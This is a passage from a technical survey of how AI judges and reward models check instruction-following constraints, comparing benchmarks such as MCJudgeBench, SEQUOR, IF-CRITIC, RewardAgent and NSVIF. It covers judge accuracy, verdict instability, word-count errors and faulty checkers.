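Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, Gemini 3 Flash's 79.4% on Precise IF corresponds to about 91% on pairs, and GLM-4.6's 51.3% to only about 73%. Gemini 3 Flash may have little room left to improve if the items that Land and Bikel flagged are mislabelled.

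The five larger judges' scores are within seven points of one another on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, but span more than 40 points on Precise IF. After correction for chance, Gemini 3 Flash scores 0.77 on LLMBar and 0.73 on Precise IF, so it detects broken constraints almost as well as off-topic responses. Qwen3-32B's corrected scores are 0.64 and 0.17.

Wen and colleagues also tested which benchmark best predicts how well a judge picks from several responses. They took 300 new instructions from a chat platform and had one of the 16 models write eight responses to each. Annotators labelled every response against a checklist. Fifteen judges then picked one response per instruction, and each judge's score is the average share of constraints that its picks met.

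When judges compared whole responses, the results ranged only from 79.6% with Llama 3.1 8B to 85.7% with GPT-5 mini. Llama's ranking score on IF-RewardBench was 0.000, so its picks were probably little better than random. This suggests that the best available judge added about six percentage points over near-random picks.

IF-RewardBench predicted the order of the judges best. Comparing each of the 15 judges with every other gives 105 comparisons. By a count from the published figures, the judge with the higher whole-response score on IF-RewardBench also picked better responses in 96 of them. The count was 85 for LLMBar's adversarial pairs, 84 for Precise IF and 83 for the RewardAgent pairs. IF-RewardBench had an advantage, though, because the experiment used the same 16 models, labelling procedure and kind of checklist as the benchmark. A test of whether users liked the chosen responses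 might have favoured a different benchmark.

The checklist had improved every prompted judge's ranking, but it didn't generally help here. Eight of the 12 judges tested with both methods picked better responses when comparing whole responses than when using the checklist. The responses GLM-4.6 picked met 83.7% of constraints without the checklist and 81.7% with it.

Ties are a likely reason. If a judge misses violations, several of the eight responses may get a perfect score on a short checklist, and the experiment then averages the quality of the tied responses. Comparing whole responses leaves fewer ties. A developer who only needs the best of eight drafts could use the checklist to rule out some drafts and then compare the rest directly, but Wen and colleagues didn't test this combination.

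## MCJudgeBench and SEQUOR: verdicts on one constraint at a time

Even with a checklist, most judges on IF-RewardBench were bad at detecting violations. Two tests from May 2026, MCJudgeBench and SEQUOR, examine this weakness more closely by having the judge give a verdict on each named constraint instead of choosing between responses. Their results seem to conflict. On MCJudgeBench, judges often count a constraint as met when the response met it only in part. On SEQUOR, they catch almost every violation but reject about a tenth of the responses that supposedly obey. Much of the difference probably comes from how each test obtained its violations.

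### Yes, partial or no

MCJudgeBench has 141 instructions with a total of 653 constraints. Lee and colleagues took the instructions from InFoBench and ComplexBench, two older benchmarks that already list each instruction's constraints. They had a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, write one response to each instruction. They chose a weak model because stronger ones tend to meet every constraint, which would leave few violations for a judge to find. Annotators then labelled each constraint "yes" (clearly met), "partial" or "no" (clearly violated or missing).

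One instruction is to write two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". The response is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." It gets a "yes" for having exactly two sentences, a "yes" for grammar and a "no" for avoiding the letter. The first sentence has no e's, but the second has four, in "near", "lone" and "tree".

A program could find those e's instantly, but it couldn't check most of the other constraints. Lee and colleagues sort the constraints into eight types, and some belong to more than one. The three types best suited to a program (required words, counts and formats) account for 171 of the 717 type labels. The rest cover things like content, style, factual accuracy and faithfulness to a supplied text.

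Three annotators independently labelled a tenth of the instructions, with high agreement (kappa = 0.88). The judge gets the instruction, the response and the full list of constraints, and returns a label for each constraint. Its prompt includes a warning not to reward fluency or style when the response breaks a constraint, so a judge that passes the fox sentence has probably overlooked the e's.

### A judge that always answers "yes"

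Most of the gold labels are "yes", so a judge that always gives that answer reaches an accuracy of 0.850 but a macro-F1 of only 0.31. For "yes", 85% of its verdicts are correct and it finds every case, and F1 is the harmonic mean of these two shares. It never uses "partial" or "no", so it scores zero on both:

$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{2 \times 0.850 \times 1}{0.850 + 1} + 0 + 0\right) \approx 0.31$$

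The table compares it with some of the judges that Lee and colleagues tested.

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.850 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 0.858 | 0.598 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, no reasoning | 0.855 | 0.518 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning | 0.836 | 0.569 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 0.828 | 0.637 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | 0.821 | 0.607 |
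| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 0.809 | 0.616 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 0.775 | 0.592 |

Lee and colleagues tested seven models, four of them both with and without reasoning, which makes 11 judges. Only three were more accurate than a judge that always answers "yes". The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got about 560 labels right, five more than that judge would.

So accuracy on this test is almost useless for finding out whether a judge misses violations. A judge could miss all 98 constraints labelled "partial" or "no" and still have higher accuracy than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has the highest macro-F1. Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four models tested with and without it, but lowered accuracy for Flash-Lite. A developer who looked only at accuracy would turn off Flash-Lite's reasoning and get a judge that is worse at telling the three labels apart.

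The accuracies are also low enough to imply false alarms. GPT-5.2 without reasoning got about 147 labels wrong, but the responses failed to fully meet only 98 constraints. Even if it misjudged all 98, it must also have marked at least 49 met constraints as "partial" or "no". By the same arithmetic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning did this at least 14 times.

Missed violations are still a serious problem. If Claude's F1 for "yes" is about 0.9, its F1 scores for the other two labels average about 0.5. Lee and colleagues found that "partial" was by far the hardest label, and most judges marked partially met constraints "yes" more often than "partial".

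The differences between the leading judges are less certain because these two labels are rare. If a judge correctly identifies 60% of the 65 constraints labelled "no", the margin of error is about 12 points either way.

### Half-met constraints in other tests

An AI judge was similarly lenient with research proposals in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026). Language models revised a proposal over several turns while a simulated user pushed for more novelty or a stronger design. Each proposal had to respect a list of hard constraints. People and the judge both labelled 486 constraints across 78 proposals. People marked 27 as violated, while the judge marked none. Including constraints that a proposal had "stretched", people flagged 61 and the judge flagged 26.

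Kruthof also wrote checkers for 104 of the 234 constraints in the test. They agreed with the judge on 96.3% of 2,981 comparisons, but kappa was only 0.16 because nearly every verdict was "met", so chance alone would produce about 95.6% agreement.

Newer judges do much better on a test with only two labels. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 2,458 human verdicts, each on a single criterion. The responses are long research reports and even longer transcripts of AI agents writing code. Peng and colleagues score judges by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria that the judge accepts and the share of unmet criteria that it rejects, so a judge that always answers "yes" scores 50%.

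Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7% on the research reports, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% on the coding transcripts. People scored 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the transcripts. These scores may be high partly because Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous criteria and had no "partial" label. In most of the remaining mistakes, judges either accepted partial evidence as full compliance or added requirements that the criterion didn't contain.

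A stricter prompt doesn't reliably fix this. When Peng and colleagues told judges to require that each constraint be met explicitly and completely, Qwen3.5-27B gained 11.8 points on the coding transcripts, but Kimi K2.6 lost 9.2. Presumably Qwen had been too lenient, and the new prompt made Kimi too strict.

Every judge model tested also lost accuracy on the coding transcripts, often more than 10 points, when it had to check four or five criteria in one call. The effect on the shorter research reports was small and mixed. MCJudgeBench also puts all of an instruction's constraints into one prompt, but this probably lowers its judges' accuracy less because its responses are far shorter.

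### How often verdicts change

A judge's verdict may also change when nothing important has changed. Lee and colleagues tested this in three ways:

- **Repetition:** the judge labels the same response five times, with the usual randomness in its output.
- **Rewording:** the judge's prompt lists the constraints in a different order, formats them differently or rearranges its sections.
- **Harmless edits:** the response changes slightly, but every gold label stays the same.

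In the pond and fox example, one edit swaps the two sentences. Another changes "glows on a still pond" to "shimmers on a tranquil pond". A language model wrote 282 such edits, and annotators kept the 201 that left all the labels unchanged.

The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed. The first column counts a constraint if any of its five verdicts differed. The second gives the chance that two runs picked from the five disagree, and is more comparable with the last two columns.

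| Judge | Any change in five runs | Two runs disagree | Reworded prompt | Edited response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 6.6% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 2.9% | 1.6% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 14.1% | 7.4% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 14.7% | 7.4% | 8.6% | 7.3% |
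| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.4% | 18.1% | 10.5% | 4.5% |

Reasoning made Claude Haiku 4.5 more accurate but much less consistent. For six of the 11 judges, rewording the prompt changed more verdicts than running the same prompt again, and for the other five it changed fewer.

Some of the changes in the last two columns may be random rather than caused by the rewording or the edits. Lee and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero for these tests, which is meant to remove randomness but doesn't remove all of it. In an experiment reported in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same 50 pairs of responses ten times at temperature zero, and its verdict changed at least once on ten of the pairs.

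*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) separated the effect of changing the judge's instructions from the variation between identical runs by also rerunning every prompt unchanged. GPT-4.1 compared two models' responses to 500 prompts. One version of its instructions asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions. With that version, the share of prompts whose outcome changed was 28.2 percentage points higher than in the unchanged reruns, but the overall score fell by only 4.09 points. The judge compared whole responses, so the figures may differ for verdicts on single constraints.

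Changed verdicts partly cancel out on MCJudgeBench too. Rewording switched 7.1% of the verdicts from GPT-5.2 without reasoning between right and wrong. Of those switches, 64% were for the worse, so its accuracy fell by about two points. For most judges the split was closer to even. These switches matter little to someone who only wants an average score, but more to a developer who uses each verdict as a training label.

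Taking a majority vote over several runs helps with random changes in a judge's verdicts. Peng and colleagues found that three to five votes gave most of the benefit. More votes from the same judge can't correct a mistake it makes every time, but another model might. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 had an average overlap of only 16% on the research reports and 21% on the coding transcripts.

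After rewording or edits, several commercial judges changed their verdicts most often on faithfulness, meaning whether a response sticks to the text it was given. For some, verdicts on factual accuracy and plausibility were also unusually unstable. Verdicts on surface features such as words, counts and formats changed less, but they weren't necessarily more accurate, because a judge can repeat the same mistake, such as overlooking an "e". Lee and colleagues report stability, but not accuracy, for each type of constraint, so MCJudgeBench can't show whether judges are better at checkable constraints than at others.

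### SEQUOR: responses told to obey or disobey

People had to label 653 constraints to find the 98 failures in MCJudgeBench. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) got labels without annotators or a checker. They told one model to satisfy a constraint and then to violate it, and used the instruction as the label. This works for constraints like "Include humor and irony" as well as for word limits.

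SEQUOR is mainly a test of whether language models keep following constraints over conversations of 50 turns. Canaverde and colleagues needed a judge for those conversations, so they first tested four candidates:

1. They drew 500 constraints from a pool of 1,446 that they had extracted from real chatbot conversations, and paired them with 500 tasks.
2. For each pair, Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote one response with instructions to satisfy the constraint and one with instructions to violate it. GPT-5.2 did the same, which made 2,000 responses in all.
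3. They inspected some of the responses by hand.
4. Each candidate judge saw one response and one constraint, and answered yes or no.

| Judge | Correct when told to satisfy | Correct when told to violate | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 84.9% | 98.1% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 87.9% | 98.4% | 93.2% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 88.3% | 98.8% | 93.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.1% | 98.6% | 94.9% |

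Half of the responses belong to each class, so always answering "yes" would score 50% here, not 85%.

All four judges caught at least 98% of the violations, probably because the violations were obvious. A model told to break a 40-word limit can write 300 words, while an accidental violation may be only 43 words long. Malik and colleagues had already found that reward models detect deliberate errors more easily than natural ones. So the high scores on SEQUOR don't show that these judges would detect the four e's in the fox sentence.

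The lower scores on the other class may partly reflect wrong labels. The gold label is "yes" even when the model tried to satisfy the constraint and failed, so a judge that correctly answers "no" is marked wrong. One constraint in the pool is "Don't use any pronouns", which a single "it" violates. Such failures could explain many of the 9% of responses that GLM-4.7 rejected, since even the best model listed on IFBench fails about a sixth of that benchmark. They can't explain why GLM-4.7 did six points better than Qwen3-235B Instruct on the same responses.

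The labels for violations are probably more reliable, because Canaverde and colleagues had removed constraints that ordinary responses tend to satisfy anyway, and the ones that remain are easy to violate.

The choice of constraints also favoured the judges. Canaverde and colleagues kept a constraint only if three AI judges agreed with one another on at least 70% of the tasks it was tried with. Those judges are also three of the four candidates in the table, so the test leaves out the constraints they disagreed on most.

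Canaverde and colleagues chose GPT-oss-120B as the judge for the conversations because it was nearly as accurate as GLM-4.7 and more efficient. If the labels are right, GPT-oss-120B wrongly rejects nearly 12% of responses that obey the constraint. Some conversations require a response to satisfy three constraints at once. If the judge's mistakes are independent, a response that satisfies all three would pass only 0.883³, or 69%, of the time. If the labels are often wrong, the true pass rate is higher. A constant error rate would lower every turn's score equally, so it wouldn't by itself cause the decline over long conversations that Canaverde and colleagues report.

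SEQUOR doesn't test semantic adherence. Its pool leaves out constraints on content, and the judge's prompt doesn't include the task. Response C from the bread example would pass a check of its word limit, and nothing in the prompt would show that the question was about staleness.

### IF-CRITIC: training on single verdicts

Researchers can also use labels for single constraints to train a better judge. *IF-CRITIC*, which appeared in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, describes a small judge trained this way. It gives an explanation and a verdict for each item on a checklist.

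Its developers started with 110,000 responses to real users' instructions. DeepSeek-R1 evaluated each response against its checklist five times, and the developers filtered the results. Two other models checked the explanations. For length constraints, a script counted the words or characters in the relevant passage, and DeepSeek-R1 revised its evaluation to match. The developers kept a verdict only if at least 75% of the remaining evaluations agreed on it. In a manual check of 353 verdicts, 96% were correct. Collecting the data cost about $4,000 in model fees, much less than the human labels for IF-RewardBench cost.

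They trained the judge to imitate these evaluations and then used DPO to correct its mistakes. The chosen and rejected evaluations in each DPO pair differed only on the constraints the judge had gotten wrong, so the training targeted those verdicts.

The table shows F1 scores for violated constraints on four test sets. People labelled the first three, and checkers labelled the fourth, Multi-IF, which extends IFEval to more languages and longer conversations.

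| Judge | EvalCritic | CFBench | TRACE | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-CRITIC | 0.806 | 0.785 | 0.739 | 0.844 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, one constraint at a time | 0.744 | 0.794 | 0.704 | 0.898 |
| o4-mini, full checklist | 0.753 | 0.761 | 0.639 | 0.900 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, one constraint at a time | 0.486 | 0.612 | 0.426 | 0.756 |

IF-CRITIC averaged 0.866 over met and violated constraints on all four sets, slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro (0.857) and o4-mini (0.849). But it was behind both on Multi-IF, the only set in which every constraint is checkable. All four judges in the table did best on Multi-IF. Its constraints are similar to IFEval's, which models have probably seen many times, and its labels don't depend on human opinion.

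*IF-CRITIC* also reports results with parts of the training removed or changed. Without the DPO stage, the average fell from 0.865 to 0.819. When DPO compared whole evaluations instead of isolating the mistaken verdicts, the average was 0.805, lower than with no DPO. Removing the counting script had a larger effect than removing any other single filter. It lowered the average from 0.865 to 0.816, with the largest drop, seven points, on Multi-IF.

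The judge also worked well as a source of rewards. The developers used three judges to train two small language models by reinforcement learning. For the two judges that gave written verdicts, the reward was the share of constraints met. The developers then measured how well the trained models followed checkable constraints in the first turn of Multi-IF.

| Reward from | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
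|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.1% | 73.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (reward model) | 75.3% | 75.6% |
| QwQ-32B (prompted judge) | 78.6% | 80.7% |
| IF-CRITIC | 81.9% | 83.8% |

Checkers produced these scores, so no AI judge could inflate them. The developers chose the version of each trained model with the highest IFEval score. This may have raised the results on Multi-IF, a similar test, but they did it for all three rewards. Each training step took about a third as long with IF-CRITIC as with QwQ-32B.

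When Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded a model only for passing programmed checks, its general chat quality fell sharply. With IF-CRITIC as the reward, Qwen's score on AlignBench, a test of general quality in Chinese, rose from 58.6 to 64.8, though its score on a programming test fell from 79.3 to 76.8. One likely reason for the better result is that IF-CRITIC's checklists include the basic task as well as the constraints, so a response that only repeats the required keywords would fail the task item.

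## Word counts, and judges that can run code

AI judges often miscount words, which a program can count exactly. In *The Metanym Game* (Nordfors, 2026), language models write templates for analogies and rate one another's templates, including for "impressive length". Five judges reported word counts from 79 to about 120 for the same template. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 79 and gave it 4 out of 10. Claude Opus 4.5 reported about 120 and gave it 6, because that count would make it about as long as the comparison templates.

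Nordfors doesn't give the true count, but a printed version with the template's slots filled in has 88 words, so the template has about 85 if each slot counts as one word. Claude's figure was therefore about 40% too high and Gemini's about 7% too low. Gemini's count for another template was 108 words, when the template has 120. Nordfors had switched off the judges' reasoning and tools, so they had to give a number without working it out first. Errors of this size don't matter if a response is three times too long, but they could easily make a judge miss the eight extra words in Response B from the bread example.

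### Why judges miscount

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list, and gives the model a number for each one. If "near" is a single token, its number doesn't show that the word contains an "e", so the model must have learned the spelling in training. This could explain mistakes like missing the four e's in the sentence about the fox. It's a weaker explanation for wrong word counts, because most common English words are single tokens, so a model that could count tokens would come fairly close. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, observed that GPT-4.1 tends to estimate the number of words instead of counting them, but they didn't test whether tokens are the cause.

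Another possible reason is that counting takes many small steps. A prompted judge can number the words one by one in its written reasoning, which a reward model can't do. The evidence is mixed. With a plain judging prompt, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 79.6% of Su and colleagues' test items right, compared with 72.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 57.4% for GPT-4.1. But reward models did slightly better than prompted judges on PPE's IFEval pairs, and written reasoning only helps a judge count words if the judge uses it to count.

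A judge might also count correctly and still prefer the longer response. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong correlation between the length of 4,000 responses and the scores a reward model gave them. This doesn't prove that the reward model valued length itself, since longer responses may also contain more useful information. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a more controlled test with maths questions, each with a concise correct answer, a wordy correct answer and a wrong one. An older reward model scored the wordy correct answers higher than the concise ones, but some of the best recent ones overcorrect and penalise wordy answers. So a preference for length can't be the general reason why current judges miss broken constraints.

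A preference for long responses would also cause mistakes only on upper limits. A judge with this preference should do well on "at least 300 words", even if it can't count. Comparing accuracy on upper and lower limits would test this explanation directly, but PPE and RewardBench 2 combine all their constraints into one score. In PPE, always choosing the longer response was right only 52% of the time, so a preference for length can't have helped or hurt much on average.

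### A word limit that decides before the judge does

In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue that judges can't compare responses fairly unless the expected length is stated. For example, a good response to "Give me information about Coco Gauff" could be a few sentences or several pages long. The researchers added a word limit to 802 prompts from AlpacaEval. A program checks the length of each response, and any response over the limit loses, however good it is. If a response meets the limit, an AI judge compares it with a baseline response that also does. The paper first appeared in June 2024 and is an early example of a length rule overriding a judge's choice.

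Each limit was the length of the shortest of three strong models' responses to the original prompt. An April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49% of prompts and won 29% of its comparisons. Llama 3 70B exceeded it on 10% and won 39%. Llama came out ahead because it met the limit more often. Among responses that met the limit, the judge favored GPT-4 Turbo, which won about 58% of its comparisons, while Llama won about 43%.

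Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that models often write far too little when asked for something long, like a 10,000-word novel.

Yuan and colleagues used the same rule to make training data. Suppose people preferred a 150-word response to a 100-word one. The researchers made one pair with a limit of 160 words, which both responses meet, and kept the original winner. They made another with a random limit between 100 and 150 words, which only the shorter one meets, so it became the winner. If people had preferred the shorter response, it won under both limits. A version of Llama 2 70B trained on the original pairs alone exceeded the limit on 65.8% of prompts. Adding the new pairs reduced this to 7.1% and raised the model's win rate from 4.6% to 13.6%.

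### RewardAgent: a new checker for each instruction

Yuan and colleagues knew that every prompt contained a word limit, because they had put it there. A general-purpose judge has to find the constraints first. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a system called RewardAgent that does this and then writes its own checkers:

1. A router reads the instruction and decides whether to check constraints, facts, both or neither. The router is a language model with a short description of each kind of check.
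2. If constraints need checking, a language model lists the ones stated in the instruction. Its prompt includes IFEval's request about Raymond III as an example.
3. The model writes a Python function for each constraint. The function takes the response and returns true or false. If it crashes, the model gets the error message and revises the code.
4. RewardAgent runs the functions and calculates the share of constraints that the response meets.
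5. It adds this share to the score from an ordinary reward model, ArmoRM. If the router also asked for a fact check, it adds that score too.

For instruction x and response y, the final score is

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

where r_RM is the reward model's score, A_x is the set of checks the router chose, and a_i is the score from check i. The weights λ and w_i are all 1.

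On the bread prompt, Response A would get 1 from the constraint check and Response B would get two-thirds, because it breaks one of three constraints. B would still win if ArmoRM scored it more than a third of a point above A, but under Yuan and colleagues' rule it would lose automatically. Response C, which doesn't explain why bread goes stale, would also get 1, because the prompt for step 2 rules out checks for the basic task. Only ArmoRM could penalise C for being off topic.

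*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* replaces this fixed sequence with a single judge trained to use code. The judge gets full reward only if its verdict is correct, its output has the required format, and its code runs without errors in at most three calls.

### The RewardAgent pairs

To test RewardAgent, Peng and colleagues built 444 pairs of responses. They started with 500 short instructions from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. GPT-4o added three to five constraints on content, style, length, keywords or format to each instruction, removed instructions that contradicted themselves, and wrote eight responses to each one that remained. Each pair contains a chosen response that meets every constraint and a rejected response that breaks at least one.

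The table shows accuracy by the number of constraints that the rejected response breaks. The last column covers all 444 pairs.

| Judge | Three or more (47 pairs) | Two (133 pairs) | One (264 pairs) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 72.3% | 66.2% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.2% | 59.4% | 51.9% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 66.2% | 54.4% | 61.1% |
| o3-mini | 81.9% | 76.3% | 64.6% | 69.9% |
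| RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini | 78.7% | 69.2% | 78.0% | 75.5% |

On pairs where only one constraint was broken, GPT-4o mini alone did little better than guessing, but RewardAgent did well using the same model to write its code. When Peng and colleagues replaced the whole constraint check with a single score from GPT-4o mini, RewardAgent's overall accuracy fell from 75.5% to 60.4%. The accuracy of a version built on smaller open models fell from 66.9% to 57.2%.

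The differences between columns are less reliable. Giving RewardAgent a search engine for its fact checks raised its accuracy on pairs with two broken constraints from 69.2% to 80.5%, although the constraint check doesn't use the search engine.

Peng and colleagues say only that the chosen responses were selected by "automated verification", while Wen and colleagues list GPT-4o as the source of the labels. If GPT-4o did label the responses, it agreed with its own labels in only 61% of pairs when it later compared the same responses as a judge. It may have found violations when it checked the constraints and then missed them when it compared whole responses, or some of the labels may be wrong. Code can't settle all of these disagreements, because some constraints concern style or content.

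RewardAgent no longer has the highest score on these pairs, since Gemini 3 Flash scored higher without code checkers in Wen and colleagues' tests.

Peng and colleagues also used RewardAgent to select training pairs for a small model, Zephyr 7B. When the candidate responses came from Zephyr itself, the trained model scored 58.2% on IFEval, compared with 52.7% when ArmoRM selected the pairs. Its general chat score was almost the same (6.1 and 6.0 out of 10). With responses from other models, RewardAgent's advantage on IFEval was only 0.8 points.

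### Turning an instruction into a formula

RewardAgent's average works for a simple list of requirements but not for a condition, such as the one in IF-RewardBench that makes the language of a description depend on what a painting shows. With separate checks for English and Chinese, every response in one language would fail one of them. If P means that the painting shows an animal, E that the response is in English, and Z that it is in Chinese, the actual requirement is

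$$(P \Rightarrow E) \land (\lnot P \Rightarrow Z)$$

or "if P then E, and if not P then Z". Su and colleagues built a system called NSVIF that writes this kind of formula.

First, a language model lists the constraints in the instruction and writes the formula as a program for Z3, a solver that works out whether logical statements can all be true together. The model then sorts the constraints into "logic" ones that code can check, such as a word count, and "semantic" ones that need interpretation, such as tone. It writes a Python checker for each logic constraint and, for each semantic one, a short prompt for a language model judge. If a Python checker keeps failing, the language model judges that constraint too. Finally, Z3 combines the answers into one verdict, and NSVIF reports which constraints the response broke.

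Su and colleagues tested NSVIF on 820 responses to writing tasks with two to ten constraints each. To create violations, they took responses they had checked by hand and changed the instructions so that the responses no longer met them. Of the 820 responses, 391 met their instructions and 429 didn't. All the methods in the table use GPT-4.1.

| Method | Accuracy | Violations accepted (of 429) | Correct responses rejected (of 391) |
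|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 57.4% | 347 | 2 |
| Judge with an automatically improved prompt | 73.8% | 41 | 173 |
| Judge that plays three roles in a debate | 78.4% | 117 | 60 |
| NSVIF without code checkers | 84.1% | 81 | 49 |
| Full NSVIF | 95.0% | 23 | 18 |

The plain judge accepted 81% of the responses that broke a constraint. Its F1 score was 69.1%, slightly above the 64.6% it would have got by accepting every response. Full NSVIF scored 94.8%.

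Most of NSVIF's improvement came from identifying the constraints and having GPT-4.1 judge them separately. That alone made it almost 27 points more accurate than the plain judge, and the code checkers added another 11 points. Su and colleagues say that the version without code checkers had particular trouble with word counts. The RewardAgent experiment can't separate these two effects, because replacing the constraint check with a single score removed both the list of constraints and the code.

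The test probably makes NSVIF look better than it is, because Su and colleagues built it from the same two types of constraint that the system distinguishes. They also limited the semantic constraints to tone and topic, since people disagree less about those than about qualities like clarity.

In all 23 cases where NSVIF wrongly accepted a response, GPT-4.1 had altered the response while passing it to the checker. The altered version met the constraints, so the code correctly accepted it. This should be easy to prevent by having ordinary software pass the original response directly. NSVIF also rejected 18 correct responses, 12 of them because GPT-4.1 misjudged a semantic constraint.

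Naming the broken constraint also helps a model correct its response. Su and colleagues selected nine instructions that GPT-4.1 had failed to follow. With NSVIF's explanations, the model followed all nine in fewer than five rounds. When told only that its response was wrong, it still failed on three of them after 15 rounds.

### Sending each constraint to the right checker

NSVIF depends on sorting the constraints correctly, and GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, put at least one in the wrong group in 508 of the 820 cases. For example, it treated a required topic as a logic constraint and wrote code that only looked for the word "education". Response C would pass the same kind of check, because it contains "starch". With GPT-4o mini, NSVIF had a much lower F1 score than the plain judge (37.3% against 66.6%), which Su and colleagues count as a failure. But its accuracy was higher (60.4% against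 54.1%). The plain judge accepted nearly everything, and F1 penalizes that mistake less than accuracy does.

When the sorting works, splitting the constraints between code and a language model seems better than using either alone. *VerIF* compares all three approaches on the RewardAgent pairs and finds that the combination does best.

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this division to test how well language models write marketing emails, product reviews and other business texts. Code checked most constraints on format, words and sentences. GPT-4o mini judged the others, such as keeping a consistent tone or supporting every claim with evidence. On a sample of 250 responses, its agreement with two human experts was 0.82 and 0.83, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.94. Purpura and colleagues call this a high degree of reliability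 but don't say which measure of agreement they used. If the figures are simple percentages, GPT-4o mini disagreed with each expert about three times as often as the experts disagreed with each other.

Using two kinds of grader also makes it hard to compare constraints. GPT-4o mini judged that every model avoided contradictions in at least 99% of responses, while code checks showed that some models rarely organised their text into lists as instructed. The models may be better at avoiding contradictions, or GPT-4o mini may be too lenient. The code was itself lenient, because it gave partial credit and counted any score of at least half as a pass.

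### When judges agree about a word limit

Baxi (2025), in *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy*, had nine language models explain concepts such as photosynthesis in exactly 35 words. Three AI judges then rated how close each response was to 35 words and, separately, how accurate the explanation was. Their agreement was almost perfect on the word limit (a kappa of 0.90) but only fair on accuracy (0.25).

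Baxi measured whether the judges agreed with one another, not whether they agreed with a program's count, so this result can be consistent with the evidence that judges can't count. He also reduced their ratings to two categories before calculating kappa. Under the scoring rules, a response could be several words off and still fall into the better category, so a rough estimate was often enough.

One of Baxi's examples shows how judges can agree on a wrong score. In a follow-up experiment, he removed requests to be helpful and detailed from the models' instructions. GPT-5's explanation of impressionism, which was supposed to be exactly 35 words, shrank from 149 words to 24. Its average score for the length requirement across all eight concepts rose to 1.00, the maximum. Under the scoring rules, the 24-word response should have scored only 4 or 5 out of 10, because it was 11 words short. The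 judges seem to have treated the required length as an upper limit.

The low kappa for accuracy may also exaggerate how much the judges disagreed. Average accuracy ratings were above 8 out of 10 for every model, so most responses probably fell into the better category. That imbalance lowers kappa even if judges usually agree.

### Testing a judge that can run the checker

Letting a judge run code changes what a constraint test measures. On Precise IF, for example, a judge with code wouldn't have to count words or search for a forbidden letter itself. It would have to notice the constraint, write a correct checker, run it on the unaltered response and give the result enough weight. These skills are useful, and both RewardAgent and NSVIF show that the steps can go wrong. But a high score would no longer show that the judge can find small violations by reading.

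Scores from judges that can run code aren't comparable with scores from judges that can't. A reward model that gets 45% on Precise IF has found some violations without running code, while a judge with code might get 95% by reproducing the test's own checker. Even that judge could lose points if its code defined a word differently from the test, for instance by counting "long-term" as two words. A developer who only wants to enforce a word limit can run the checker directly instead of using a judge.

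A judge could also use code to catch every broken word limit without getting any better at noticing that Response C doesn't answer the question. The gap between its Precise IF and Focus scores would then shrink or even reverse.

Constraints that require both interpretation and counting would still be a useful test for judges that can run code. For example, IF-RewardBench includes a limit of eight words per title, and a judge would have to understand the response well enough to pick out the titles before a program could count their words.

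## When the program's label is wrong

A judge that counts "long-term" as two words may lose points because the test's checker counts it as one, and it isn't obvious which count is wrong. The checker's label can also mislead when the checker misreads a response that obeys the constraint, when a response passes by a trick that defeats the purpose of the instruction, or when a response follows the instruction as intended but is so much worse than the other response that a sensible judge would prefer the other.

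### Responses that the checker misreads

The short checker for the bread prompt has two faults. It counts every run of letters as a word, so an apostrophe splits "doesn't" into "doesn" and "t". It would count a 39-word response that contains "doesn't" and "it's" as 41 words and fail it for exceeding the 40-word limit. The checker also requires a space after each asterisk, though the prompt doesn't, so it would find no bullets in a response whose lines begin "\*Bread". Sentences are harder to count. A program that ends a sentence at every full stop counts three sentences in "Dr. Lee stores bread at 3.5 degrees."

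*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* reports an audit of IFEval and lists the prompts that its researchers rewrote. The list contains 49 of IFEval's 541 prompts.

| Fault | Prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The checker expects English, but the prompt doesn't say so | 29 | a critique in capital letters |
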